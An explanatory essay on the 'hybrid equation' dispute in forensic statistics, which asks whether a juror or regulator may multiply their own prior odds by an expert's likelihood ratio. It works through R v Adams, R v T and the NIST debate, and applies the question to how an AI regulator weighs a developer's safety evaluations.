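# May an AI regulator multiply its own prior odds by a developer's likelihood ratio? The forensic dispute over the "hybrid equation" and its lesson

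## Prior odds, likelihood ratios and whose numbers they are

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable a finding is if one claim is true than if a rival claim is true. Forensic scientists in Europe, New Zealand and parts of Australia report their findings this way, and those in the United States do so mainly for DNA, as Cuellar notes in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025). They give the ratio to someone else, such as a juror or a judge, who already has some view of the case. Forensic scientists and statisticians disagree about whether that person may express their own view as odds and multiply those odds by the expert's ratio. The same question comes up when an AI developer tells a regulator how strongly its tests support the safety of a new model.

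### Odds, and what a finding does to them

Odds are one probability divided by another. Someone who gives one claim a probability of 0.8 and its rival 0.2 holds odds of 4 to 1 on the first. The rival claims are called propositions. If the two cover every possibility, the odds convert back into a probability of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A person's prior odds are the odds they hold before learning a piece of evidence, and their posterior odds are the odds they hold afterwards.

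Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, two statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have been the main critics of the multiplying step. Their 2017 paper, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, introduces the ratio with two urns. The first urn holds 99 red balls and one green ball; the second holds 99 green and one red. Someone picks an urn out of sight and draws a ball at random, which turns out to be red. The probability of a red ball is 99% from the first urn and 1% from the second, so the likelihood ratio is 99 in favour of the first. A green ball would have given a ratio of 1/99, equally strong evidence for the second urn.

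The ratio alone does not settle which urn it was. Suppose the person rolled a die and took the first urn only on a six. The prior odds on the first urn are then 1 to 5, and Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the rest:

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the odds are 1/5 × 99 = 19.8 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Counting gives the same answer. In 600 rounds of this game, the die selects the first urn about 100 times, which yields 99 red balls, and the second urn about 500 times, which yields 5. Of the 104 red balls, 99 came from the first urn, so the odds are 99 to 5, or 19.8 to 1.

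The same red ball gives different posterior odds if the prior is different. Had the first urn been a one-in-a-thousand choice, the posterior odds that the ball came from it would be 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. Mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, and Cuellar uses an altered version of a real case to show how large the error can be. A murdered man's jacket lacked a zipper pull tab, and police found a matching tab in the defendant's backyard. A shop employee had ordered five million zippers of that kind for the state, and Cuellar guesses that tabs of other kinds outnumbered these by 100 to 1. A match is then certain if the tab came from the jacket and has a probability of 1 in 101 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 101. That sounds damning, but the prior odds that this tab, out of 505 million others, came from this jacket are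 1 to 505 million, so the posterior odds are only about 1 to 5 million.

### Bayes' rule, written three times

Anyone who knows what the urns contain will assign the same 99% and 1%, but with most evidence, people can assign different probabilities. In *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, Lund and Iyer (2024) imagine three people watching a mechanical device toss a coin eight times, giving five heads and then three tails. The three people give the probability of heads on the ninth toss as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.325. The one who answers 0.325 suspects that each toss depends on the one before it. All three have followed the laws of probability, but their background information differs. Background information is everything a person takes as given when assigning a probability, including modelling assumptions that others may reject.

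Supporters of likelihood ratios accept this too. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, which teaches DNA scientists how to report, holds that a ratio of two probabilities must be personal because probability is personal. In a plain-language account of the 2017 paper, NIST described two experts testifying about whether a blueberry stain came from a particular pie. One could report a ratio of 50 and the other 500 without either being mistaken.

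It therefore matters whose numbers go into the rule. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, write it out separately for each party. For the recipient, the person who has to decide something, it reads:

Recipient's posterior odds = recipient's prior odds × recipient's likelihood ratio

For the expert who examined the evidence:

Expert's posterior odds = expert's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

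A third version takes one number from each person:

Recipient's posterior odds = recipient's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

This last line is the hybrid equation. Lund and Iyer gave it that name in 2017 and by 2024 were calling it "Deferential Bayes". They believe it departs from Bayes' rule, but other forensic scholars disagree.

The expert's likelihood ratio and the recipient's measure different things. A DNA analyst assesses how probable the observed profile is under each proposition. A juror has not examined the profile but has heard the analyst report a number, so the juror's own ratio compares the probability of hearing that number under each proposition. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, whom Lund and Iyer quote, called this "subjective squared", a judgement about somebody else's judgement. The two ratios may be equal but need not be. If a juror with prior odds of 1 to 10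 hears an expert report a ratio of 100, the hybrid equation gives posterior odds of 10 to 1. But if the juror thinks a report of 100 is only five times as probable under the first proposition as under the second, the juror's own posterior odds are 1 to 2.

In the zipper case, the posterior odds do not depend on the guess about how many non-matching tabs there were, provided one person makes the guess. Cuellar warns that the answer may be sensitive to this guess. But if non-matching tabs outnumber matching ones by 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, the likelihood ratio falls from 101 to 11, the prior odds rise to 1 to 55 million, and the posterior odds are still 1 to 5 million. The result changes if the expert guesses 100 and the juror guesses 10. The hybrid equation then multiplies the expert's 101 by the juror's 1 to 55 million and gives about 1 to 545,000, which is about nine times the odds either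 of them would have reached alone.

### Why the hybrid form looks natural

Still, the hybrid equation matches how courts divide work, with the expert knowing the science and the recipient knowing the rest of the case. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* argues that prior odds depend on everything outside the expert's evidence, so a pathologist who assessed them would be working outside their expertise, whereas the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio draw directly on a pathologist's experience.

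Official guidance reinforces the split. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies to England and Wales, an expert should not see information irrelevant to the task, which can include a defendant's previous convictions. An expert who follows this rule cannot form sensible prior odds on guilt. The guidance favours a calculated, numerical ratio wherever the data allow one, and leaves the broader judgement to the "trier of fact", meaning whoever decides the case. With the roles divided this way, multiplication seems simply to combine the two contributions. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* takes this approach. The fact-finder settles the prior odds, which can then be combined with the likelihood ratio. But the same passage acknowledges that the scientist and the fact-finder work from different background information.

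Reporting a single likelihood ratio is also practical, because it can serve twelve jurors who start from different prior odds, and the expert need not tell any of them what to conclude. Some writers have the expert explicitly instruct jurors to multiply their odds by this ratio. Lund and Iyer quote a 1992 text by Bernard Robertson and Tony Vignaux in which the expert is to tell the court, "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Lund and Iyer think the instruction is more often implied, as when a textbook prints Bayes' rule without saying whose odds and whose ratio it means, then adds that supplying the ratio is the scientist's job. They wrote in 2022 that expecting a juror to form a separate ratio after that is like recommending coffee to someone, explaining that you are the one who makes it, handing over a cup, and then waiting for them to brew their own.

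In a recent example, Cuellar keeps the hybrid form despite knowing the objection. Cuellar recommends that decision makers multiply their prior odds directly by the expert's ratio, and leaves for further work what would change if they formed their own ratio and took the expert's trustworthiness into account.

### A regulator, a developer and a reported 20

In the AI version of the problem, a developer takes the expert's place. A developer is a company that builds and releases AI models, and European law calls it a "provider". The recipient is a regulator, a public body with legal powers over developers, such as the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks their models may pose, as Mougan, Morlock and colleagues explain in *The science and practice of proportionality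 in AI risk evaluations* (2026).

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, so that people can judge its risk. Mougan and colleagues discuss one called CyberGym, in which a model tries to find and exploit weaknesses in open-source software. Other evaluations give a model hundreds of harmful requests and count how often it complies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

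An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists specialised private evaluators such as Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. National governments also run evaluations. Most outside evaluators have worked through an external interface to the model, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer arrangement. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks probing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

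Suppose a regulator must choose between two propositions about a new model, that its risk is acceptable or that it is unacceptable. A likelihood ratio above 1 will always favour "acceptable". The regulator starts with prior odds of 1 to 1, and the developer reports a likelihood ratio of 20 from its safety evaluations. Under the hybrid equation, the regulator's posterior odds are 1 × 20, or 20 to 1 that the risk is acceptable, a probability of about 95%. A more suspicious regulator who began at 1 to 20 would end at even odds. Later sections reuse this reported ratio of 20.

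A likelihood ratio of 20 is plausible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the evidence from a clean test, in which the model produces no harmful output. (Kaur's ratio has "elevated risk" on top, so a 20 here is a 0.05 there.) Suppose an unacceptable model gives a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. Each harmless answer is then slightly more probable from the acceptable model, 0.995 against 0.990, and these ratios multiply over independent prompts. After 520 harmless answers the combined ratio is nearly 14, and after 595 it reaches 20. If both harm rates are ten times lower, 520 harmless answers give a ratio of only 1.3.

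So a developer's likelihood ratio of 20 would depend on the two harm rates the developer chose and on its assumption that the prompts are independent. Those choices are part of the developer's background information, and the regulator might not share them. Much like the forensic textbooks, Kaur writes the update as prior odds times the likelihood ratio, without saying whose odds or whose ratio they are. This matters in practice because, as Kaur observes, regulators have begun to treat developers' published evaluations as their main evidence.

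The regulator's own likelihood ratio would treat the developer's report as the evidence. It would be the probability that this developer would report 20 if the risk is acceptable, divided by the probability that it would report 20 if the risk is not acceptable. With invented figures of 60% and 3%, the regulator's ratio is also 20, and its odds come to 20 to 1, as in the hybrid equation. If the figures are 60% and 30%, the same report gives a ratio of 2 and odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

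## R v Adams: an English jury shown how to multiply

In January 1995 a London jury had to decide whether Denis Adams had raped a woman who said he did not look like her attacker. The case against Adams was a DNA match. His lawyers feared the match would outweigh all the evidence in his favour, so they called a statistician, Peter Donnelly, to explain Bayes' rule and show the jurors how to combine the laboratory's figure for the match with the rest of the evidence. Appeal judges later condemned the method twice, though not for the reason Lund and Iyer would give.

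The prosecution put the probability that an innocent man's DNA would match at 1 in 200 million. According to Aitken and Taroni's *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (2008), the defence answered that 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, could be more appropriate. Apart from the DNA, the only evidence connecting Adams with the crime was that he lived locally. The victim had described a man of 20 to 25. According to the Open University's teaching material on the case, Adams was 37 and the victim guessed his age at 40 to 42. She did not pick him out at an identity parade. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi, which the prosecution did not challenge.

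### The jurors' numbers and the experts'

The DNA evidence came with a number and the alibi did not. Donnelly therefore suggested probabilities for the other evidence that jurors might well think reasonable, as Balding (1997) explains in *Probable cause?*. These are the illustrative values, with the DNA figures from each side:

| Item | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Odds or ratio | Whose number |
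|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | – | – | 1 to 200,000 | Jurors' own, with a suggestion from the defence |
| Victim does not identify Adams | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 | Jurors' own, with a suggestion from the defence |
| Girlfriend's alibi | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1/2 | Jurors' own, with a suggestion from the defence |
| DNA match | 1 | 1 in 2 million (defence) or 1 in 200 million (prosecution) | 2 million or 200 million | Experts' |

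The prior odds reflect the number of local men aged roughly 18 to 60. Multiplying the first three rows gives odds of 1 to 3.6 million, so there was no case without the DNA. Dawid (2004) calculates in *Probability and Statistics in the Law* that the defence's ratio of 2 million gives posterior odds of 5 to 9, a probability of guilt of about 36%. The defence's middle figure of 20 million gives 5.6 to 1, or 85%, and the prosecution's 200 million gives 56 to 1, or 98%. Accounts of the inputs differ a little, since Balding says the defence suggested final odds as low as 3 to 1 on guilt, or 75%. But a jury has to be sure of guilt, and both 36% and 75% are far too low for that.

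This is the hybrid equation, in which the jurors were to supply the first three numbers and take the fourth from a witness. But the two sides in Adams's case offered DNA ratios a hundred times apart, and the equation has no rule for choosing between experts. Each juror had to decide how far to believe each side, which meant judging the reports as well as the DNA.

Both DNA figures were probabilities of a coincidental match, so they left out other ways an innocent man might come to match, such as laboratory error. Suppose a juror believed that a laboratory would mistakenly report a match for one innocent man in 100,000 (an invented figure). For that juror, a reported match is at most about 100,000 times as probable if Adams is guilty as if he is innocent, whichever side is right about coincidence. Even with the prosecution's figure, the posterior odds of guilt are then about 1 to 36, compared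 with 56 to 1 under the hybrid equation.

Donnelly's suggested prior odds mattered just as much. In paternity cases, DNA analysts often set the prior odds themselves. *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments* (Thompson, Vuille and colleagues, 2013) describes analysts who assume odds of 1 to 1, multiply by a likelihood ratio of a million, and report a 0.999999 probability that the man is the father. They assume the same odds even if he is an infertile cosmonaut who was in space when the child was conceived. If someone had assumed prior odds of 1 to 1 for Adams, the defence's own figures would have given odds of guilt of about 111,000 to 1 instead of 5 to 9.

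American courts have generally refused to hear such probabilities in criminal trials, where a starting probability of one half is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Thompson and colleagues argue that forensic scientists should leave prior and posterior odds to whoever decides the case. Otherwise the same evidence may be counted twice. For instance, an analyst might lower the odds because of an alibi, and jurors who also hear about it might lower them again.

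### Two appeals

The jury convicted Adams. In April 1996 the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction, holding among other things that the trial judge had summed up the Bayesian evidence incorrectly. In *Regina v Adams*, Lord Justice Rose also attacked the method itself, saying it "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". In his view, jurors weigh evidence by common sense and knowledge of the world, and putting a percentage on one item in isolation is artificial.

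Rose also objected, more practically, that jurors who broadly agreed about the strength of some evidence might still choose different numbers for it, and that an average would reflect nobody's view. Using the case's own figures, including the defence's figure for the DNA, a juror who gives the victim's evidence a ratio of 1/9 reaches a 36% probability of guilt, while one who gives it 1/3 reaches 63%.

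That is a difficulty for a jury trying to apply the formula as one body. But jurors have to agree on a verdict, not on a probability, and each could do the calculation separately. The two jurors in this example would both acquit. They would have disagreed even without putting numbers on their views, although the numbers might have made the disagreement harder to ignore.

Because the prosecution had not objected to Donnelly's evidence at the trial, the appeal judges heard no argument on whether it was admissible, and their remarks did not bind later courts. The defence offered the evidence again at the retrial that September. This time the prosecution objected, but the judge let it in. After consulting the prosecution, the defence gave the jurors a form with spaces for their own probabilities, and the court gave them calculators. The jury convicted Adams again.

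In October 1997 the Court of Appeal, now led by the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Bingham, upheld the second conviction. The judges called this kind of evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". They ruled that, unless a case has special features, expert evidence should not be used to induce jurors to assign numbers to probabilities arising from non-scientific evidence.

The ruling therefore excluded the jurors' three numbers but not the experts' number. Lund and Iyer make nearly the opposite complaint. They accept jurors having their own odds but object to jurors adopting someone else's likelihood ratio. The judges' reasons also apply less strongly to an AI regulator, which can hire statisticians, take months, and record how it reached its figure. So *Adams* is a weak precedent against a regulator putting numbers on its own beliefs, and it does not settle whether the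 regulator may use a developer's likelihood ratio.

The court set out its preferred alternative in July 1996, in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which involved a different Adams. Under its model direction, the jury hears roughly how many men in the country would share the DNA profile, then considers whether the other evidence makes them sure that the defendant, and not another man in that small group, left the stain. This avoids the formula but keeps much of the arithmetic. In an example of Dawid's, 30 million other men could have committed a crime and the match probability is 1 in 10 million. About three innocent men should match in addition to the culprit, so on the DNA alone a matching suspect has a one in four chance of being guilty. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since prior odds of 1 to 30 million multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 10 million are odds of 1 to 3.

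Jurors following this direction still rely on the expert's figure. Lord Justice Phillips said the DNA evidence could be highly probative in combination with other evidence, as long as nobody had grounds to question the match or the statistics drawn from it. That proviso is important because a juror who has reason to doubt the match needs a different ratio from the expert's.

Balding found it troubling to keep the formula from jurors when many people regard it as the only satisfactory way to reason about uncertainty. Dawid thought the ban left jurors at risk of committing the prosecutor's fallacy.

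### Shoe marks and R v T

In 2010 the Court of Appeal considered the expert's part of the multiplication, the likelihood ratio. A jury had convicted a man known as T of murder, partly because marks at the scene resembled the soles of his Nike trainers. An examiner from the Forensic Science Service (FSS), then the main forensic laboratory in England and Wales, testified that there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that T's shoes had made the marks.

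That word was based on a calculation that the jury never saw. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) describes it. The sole pattern appeared on 20% of the shoes in an FSS database, which gave a likelihood ratio of 5. About half of such shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Multiplying these by two more ratios, for size and damage, gave roughly 100.

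Under cross-examination, the examiner said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole over roughly a decade, and that British shops had sold some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. The periods differ, but dividing the first figure by the second suggests that about one pair in 380 had the pattern, rather than one in five. Replacing 5 with 380 would raise the combined ratio from about 100 to about 7,600. The choice of database was part of the examiner's background information, and the jury could not have inferred it from the word "moderate".

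In *Regina v T*, the court allowed T's appeal. It held that examiners should not use likelihood ratios for footwear, where it thought the data too poor, and limited the use of such ratios to DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. Lord Justice Thomas added that an examiner who goes beyond saying that a shoe could or could not have made a mark should make clear that the view is subjective, and should not call it "scientific".

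Forensic scientists were dismayed. *Evidence evaluation* (2011) warned that readers might take the judgment to oppose logical interpretation of evidence altogether, and one critic quoted by the Open University called it "a judicial blunder". Redmayne and colleagues agreed with the court about disclosure but thought it was wrong about likelihood ratios. They pointed out that "could have made" is true of any shoe that fits, however common. In an earlier case, a jury had convicted Barry George of murder after hearing about a particle of gunshot residue in his pocket. On appeal it emerged that the particle was equally probable whether or not George had fired the gun, so its likelihood ratio was 1. Telling a jury that the residue "could have" come from the gun would have concealed this.

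Redmayne and colleagues also defended the FSS database. It held only 8,122 shoes, against 42 million sold each year, but they came from crime suspects, whose shoes may be more like a burglar's than the general public's are. Redmayne and colleagues did not decide whether the data were good enough, but thought the court should have asked whether they could justify a claim as modest as "moderate support". Later judges read *T* narrowly. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that DNA experts must have match statistics before they may give an opinion on the significance of DNA evidence.

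### What a court can demand of an expert

A juror who uses an expert's ratio at least does so in a system designed to test experts. Under the Criminal Procedure Rules of England and Wales, experts must give an objective and unbiased opinion, and this duty to the court overrides any obligation to whoever pays them. Their reports must detail the information they relied on. The other side may cross-examine them and call an expert of its own.

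In *Adams*, a rival estimate put the DNA likelihood ratio at 2 million instead of 200 million. But in *T*, the examiner's report omitted the calculation, and cross-examination produced sales figures that made the match look more damning. The disclosure rule proved useful only later, when others could see the working and a second expert checked it. The Open University notes that a mistake came to light because the examiner had set out the reasoning. It might have gone unnoticed if the examiner had only asserted "moderate support".

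Cross-examination is also difficult. McCaul, in *The challenge of expert evidence*, quotes a 2017 warning from Lord Hodge, a Supreme Court judge, that lawyers should not underestimate how hard it is to cross-examine a well-prepared expert, even with help from an expert of their own. In one experiment reviewed in Hans (2025), *Juries Judging Science*, cross-examination did not make student mock jurors any better at telling good expert evidence from bad.

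Rival experts have more effect, but sometimes in the wrong direction. In an experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, members of the public read a case summary containing either strong or weak expert research, and some also read testimony from an opposing expert. The opponent made them more sceptical of the first expert even when the research was strong. Hans also reports a study of fingerprint evidence in which a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution expert's testimony by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the method's error rates worked less well, although jurors would need those rates to form their own likelihood ratio.

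All this assumes the defence can find and pay for a competent expert. Anthony Ray Hinton spent nearly thirty years on death row in Alabama after a trial that depended on whether bullets came from a particular revolver. Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed the state would pay no more than $1,000 for experts, so hired a witness the lawyer knew was inadequate. The US Supreme Court held in 2014 that this mistake fell below the constitutional standard for defence lawyers, and Alabama released Hinton the following year.

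The prosecution rarely has this problem, because many American crime laboratories belong to police forces. In 2009 the US National Research Council recommended removing public laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. In England the government closed the FSS in 2012, and police forces now buy their tests from private companies or run them in-house. A scientist who owes a duty to the court can therefore still depend on the police for work. Judges may not make up for that dependence. In its 2011 report the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, shared a parliamentary committee's concern that criminal courts were admitting expert opinion too readily and with too little scrutiny.

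### What lay people do with the number

The *Adams* judges expected Bayes' rule to confuse jurors. Psychologists have mostly studied the simpler question of how people respond to an expert's number without being told how to use it. Much of this work uses the random match probability, the chance that a person picked at random would match. If the true source is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the match probability, so a match probability of 1% corresponds to a ratio of 100.

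Hans describes two common mistakes. Some people hear that an innocent person has a 1% chance of matching and conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. With the prior odds from *Adams*, a likelihood ratio of 100 would leave the odds of guilt at only 1 to 2,000. Other people ignore the evidence altogether because many others would match too, even though the same ratio raises the odds of guilt a hundredfold.

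Wording also affects how people weigh the evidence. According to Hans, people find a match probability of 0.001 more impressive than "1 in 1,000", perhaps because the second draws their attention to the one. Verbal scales such as the one in *T* don't solve the problem, since mock jurors distinguish weak cases from strong ones better when they hear numerical probabilities. In experiments that Kristy Martire and colleagues published in 2013, some people who read that a finding gave weak support to the prosecution became less inclined to think the defendant guilty, although no likelihood ratio above 1 should have that effect.

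William Thompson and Eryn Newman tested likelihood ratios in a 2015 experiment, which Cuellar cites as evidence that lay people find them difficult. More than 500 people recruited online considered a criminal case with either a DNA match or a shoeprint match. An expert gave the strength of the match, which varied, as a match probability, a likelihood ratio or a verbal equivalent. Stronger DNA evidence led to more guilty verdicts in all three formats. Stronger shoeprint evidence did so only when the expert gave a match probability, and people gave the shoeprint less weight than Thompson and Newman's Bayesian model implied they should.

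For DNA, however, the participants' judgements fitted that model fairly well. Besides the prior odds and the expert's ratio, the model took account of each participant's own estimate of the risk of a laboratory error or a frame-up. In an earlier study in Hans's review, mock jurors likewise gave a DNA match more or less weight depending on what they already believed about laboratory mistakes and deliberate tampering. Nobody had taught these people to form their own likelihood ratio, but for DNA they seem to have been doing something close to it.

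## The 2017 NIST paper and the replies to it

In 1977 the statistician Dennis Lindley published a Bayesian method for weighing forensic evidence, using glass from a broken window as the example. As Lund and Iyer present it, every term in Lindley's equation, including the likelihood ratio, belongs to the person deciding the case. Lindley still held this view decades later, when he told an imagined juror in a book that Bayes' rule "needs your likelihood ratio". Lund and Iyer quoted the passage in 2022.

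In the years between, many forensic scientists kept the equation but put the expert's ratio into it. Lund and Iyer objected in 2017 that Bayesian theory does not support this swap. Eleven specialists replied that nobody had ever proposed it, so the argument became partly about what people in the field had been recommending.

### What Bayesian theory covers

Writers who call Bayes' rule the rational way to handle uncertainty often defend it with an argument about bets. Suppose someone gives a defendant's guilt a probability of 0.7 and innocence a probability of 0.5. That person should be willing to pay £7 for a ticket worth £10 if the defendant is guilty, and £5 for one worth £10 if the defendant is innocent. The two tickets cost £12 together and pay out £10 either way, so the person is certain to lose £2. No set of such bets guarantees a loss for someone whose probabilities obey the usual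 laws.

But the argument is only a test of whether one person's beliefs are consistent with each other. Lund and Iyer quote the statistician Joseph Kadane's remark that someone could consistently believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Two experts who report ratios of 50 and 500 for the same stain can both pass the test, and so can a juror who uses neither figure. The theory does not rank one person's numbers above another's, so Lund and Iyer concluded that it does not support recommending that a juror adopt the expert's ratio. They called such a recommendation "indefensible", although they allowed that a juror might accept the expert's ratio if it was close enough to the juror's own.

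One reason it may not be close is that "innocent" usually covers several scenarios, and the likelihood ratio has to average over them:

Likelihood ratio = P(finding if guilty) ÷ [w₁ × P(finding in scenario 1) + w₂ × P(finding in scenario 2) + …]

Each weight w is the probability of that scenario if the defendant is innocent. (If "guilty" covers several scenarios, the numerator is a weighted average too.) Suppose a DNA trace is certain to match if the defendant left it, has a 1 in 100 chance of matching if the defendant's brother did, and a one in a million chance if a stranger did. An expert who never considers the brother reports a ratio of a million. A juror who has heard that the brother was in town, and gives a weight of 10% to his having left the trace, gets 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.000001), or about 1,000. The expert and the juror agree on every match probability, but their ratios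 differ by a factor of about a thousand because they weight the scenarios differently.

The weights depend on the rest of the case, and the expert does not know what weights the juror would choose. This undermines the division of work in which the expert supplies the ratio and the juror supplies everything that depends on the rest of the case.

### One number or a range

Lund and Iyer's other main complaint was that a single ratio hides how much it depends on the expert's choice of statistical model. To show this, they returned to a problem in which an analyst measures the refractive index of glass, or how strongly it bends light. The analyst has ten readings from a broken window and five from fragments found on a suspect, all between 1.51840 and 1.51850.

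Close agreement means little if most windows give similar readings, or if readings from one window vary widely. The analyst therefore needs two curves, one for how windows differ and one for how readings vary within a window. Lund and Iyer used data on 2,269 glass samples for the first curve, 33 of which had a refractive index of 1.5184 or 1.5185. They used 49 readings from a single pane for the second.

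Textbook examples, including Lindley's, assume that readings within a window follow a bell curve. Lund and Iyer instead counted as plausible any curve that passed a standard statistical test of fit. Bell curves were only a tiny fraction of these. They then calculated the likelihood ratio under sets of assumptions that ran from strict (a bell curve) to loose (almost any smooth curve). They called the arrangement of assumptions a "lattice" and the resulting ranges, which widen as the assumptions loosen, an "uncertainty pyramid". The choice of curve substantially changed the ratio, even though they had tried only a small part of what the data allowed.

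In a second illustration, a computer program scored the similarity of simulated fingerprints. Among 100,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the highest score was 36. For a score of 37, the data put a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit. An expert who reports a specific likelihood ratio for that score must rely on a modelling assumption.

The more permissive the test of plausibility, the wider these ranges are. One of the curves in the glass example jumps at exactly the average reading of the fifteen fragments, and Lund and Iyer grant that an analyst might find it unrealistic. They kept it because an analyst who drops such curves after setting the test has in effect changed the test. That is a fair precaution, but a range that includes curves nobody believes may exaggerate how far informed people would disagree. Lund and Iyer also did not expect the range to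 be wide in every case. They thought that thorough checks would probably lead most people to accept the reported ratio for a good-sized DNA sample from very few people.

An AI developer could do the same exercise. In the earlier example, 595 harmless answers give a ratio of 20 or only about 1.3, depending on which harm rates the developer assumes. A regulator told only "20" would not know that other assumptions give a much lower ratio. Given both figures, it could ask which rates the developer has reason to believe.

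### The replies

NIST announced the paper under a headline about its experts urging caution, and later changed the headline to make clear that NIST itself was not recommending a policy. Other forensic scientists worried about the effect on courts. *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the argument was raised in an Australian case eleven days after the paper appeared. The reply's eleven authors included several leading advocates of likelihood ratios, and one of them, Michael Coble, listed NIST's own genetics group as an affiliation.

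They agreed with Lund and Iyer that the hybrid equation is "indefensible" and stated that a juror or judge "must assign their own LR". But they complained that Lund and Iyer had attacked a straw man, since "to our knowledge, no one has ever suggested this swap", and the 2017 paper cited nobody who had recommended it.

Gittelson and colleagues think that the expert instead reports a ratio and explains the propositions, data, methods and validation behind it. Lawyers then cross-examine the expert, who may have to answer other scientists or consider further propositions, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the ratio. Gittelson and colleagues consider jurors very unlikely to think in terms of odds at all, so they see the worry about the hybrid equation as having little practical importance.

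This account answers part of the objection about scenarios. If the lawyers tell the expert about the brother, the expert can report one ratio against the brother and another against a stranger. Gittelson and colleagues say that experts should settle the propositions with both sides, ideally before testifying, but admit that this sometimes happens only in court. Even when the expert reports both ratios, the juror has to decide how to weight them.

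A juror who chooses to "accept" a ratio of 100 and multiplies their prior odds by it has used the hybrid equation. Suppose the juror is 90% sure that the expert is competent. A competent expert would report 100 in half of all cases where the suspect is the source and in 0.5% of cases where the suspect is not. An incompetent expert would report it in a quarter of cases either way. The report is then 0.475 ÷ 0.0295, or about 16, times as probable if the suspect is the source as if the suspect is not. By accepting the 100, the juror ignores their doubt about the expert and overstates the evidence about sixfold. The "modify" option allows for the right answer, but Gittelson and colleagues do not explain how a juror would find it.

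They also said that Lund and Iyer's proposals were already normal practice, because courts often explore an expert's assumptions. *R v T* fits that claim poorly, because the jury never saw the calculation behind the examiner's "moderate" support.

Their best technical criticism is that Lund and Iyer called the gap between the expert's ratio and the juror's the important uncertainty, but produced their ranges by varying only the expert's models. In 2017 Lund and Iyer had defined the juror's ratio as the one a juror would reach after carefully reviewing everything the expert had seen. On that definition, a range of models is at least a rough guide to the ratios jurors might reach. By 2022 they were defining it as the juror's ratio for the message received from the expert, which also depends on how far the juror trusts the expert's skill and motives. Reanalysing the glass can't measure that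 trust. For the same reason, a developer's range of 1.3 to 20 would leave out any doubt about whether the developer chose its tests fairly.

Morrison (2017), in a response to the NIST announcement, also accused Lund and Iyer of attacking a straw man, and Gittelson and colleagues cited this in support of their own charge. But Morrison, a forensic speech scientist, meant a different straw man, the idea that likelihood ratios must rest on an expert's untested personal judgement. Morrison agreed that some advocates work that way, and objected to it too. Morrison thought it better to calculate the ratio from relevant data with a statistical model, then test the whole system on pairs of samples whose origin the testers know.

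Morrison does not claim that this removes every judgement. If witnesses saw a blond offender and the police arrest a blond suspect, the value of the match depends on how common blond hair is in the relevant population, which might be that of Stockholm or Beijing. If half of one population and one person in a thousand of the other were blond (invented figures), the ratio would be 2 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Morrison proposes that the expert tell the jury which population they used, so that the jury can decide whether the choice was appropriate.

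Lund and Iyer had anticipated this answer. They wrote that stating an assumption lets a trained audience judge whether the analysis is reasonable, but does not show what other reasonable analyses would have given. Morrison thought it irrelevant in court whether a different model would have produced a different number. A judge deciding whether to admit evidence from a system, he argued, needs to know whether that system performs well enough in conditions like those of the case.

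That works as a test for admitting evidence. But the jury still has to decide how strong the evidence is, and two systems that perform well on average could give different ratios in a particular case. Morrison suggests the jury could then put more trust in the system with the better test results.

### Did anyone recommend the swap?

In 2017 Lund and Iyer cited a textbook and a European guideline as examples of experts forming likelihood ratios to give to others, but they quoted no one telling jurors to adopt those ratios. They supplied quotations in 2022, some of which prove more than others.

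The weakest come from Ian Evett, a British forensic scientist who later signed the 2018 reply. In articles from 1987 and 1998, he wrote that courts ask how probable guilt is given the evidence, and that scientists should address how probable the evidence is given guilt or innocence. There he separates the two questions but doesn't say what the court should do with the scientist's answer.

A 2020 article by John Buckleton and others goes further, making the scientist responsible for assigning the likelihood ratio and leaving "the prior or posterior odds" to the fact-finders. A juror could still form their own ratio, but the article does not include this in its list of tasks. Eight of its authors had signed the 2018 reply, which said that jurors must form their own ratio.

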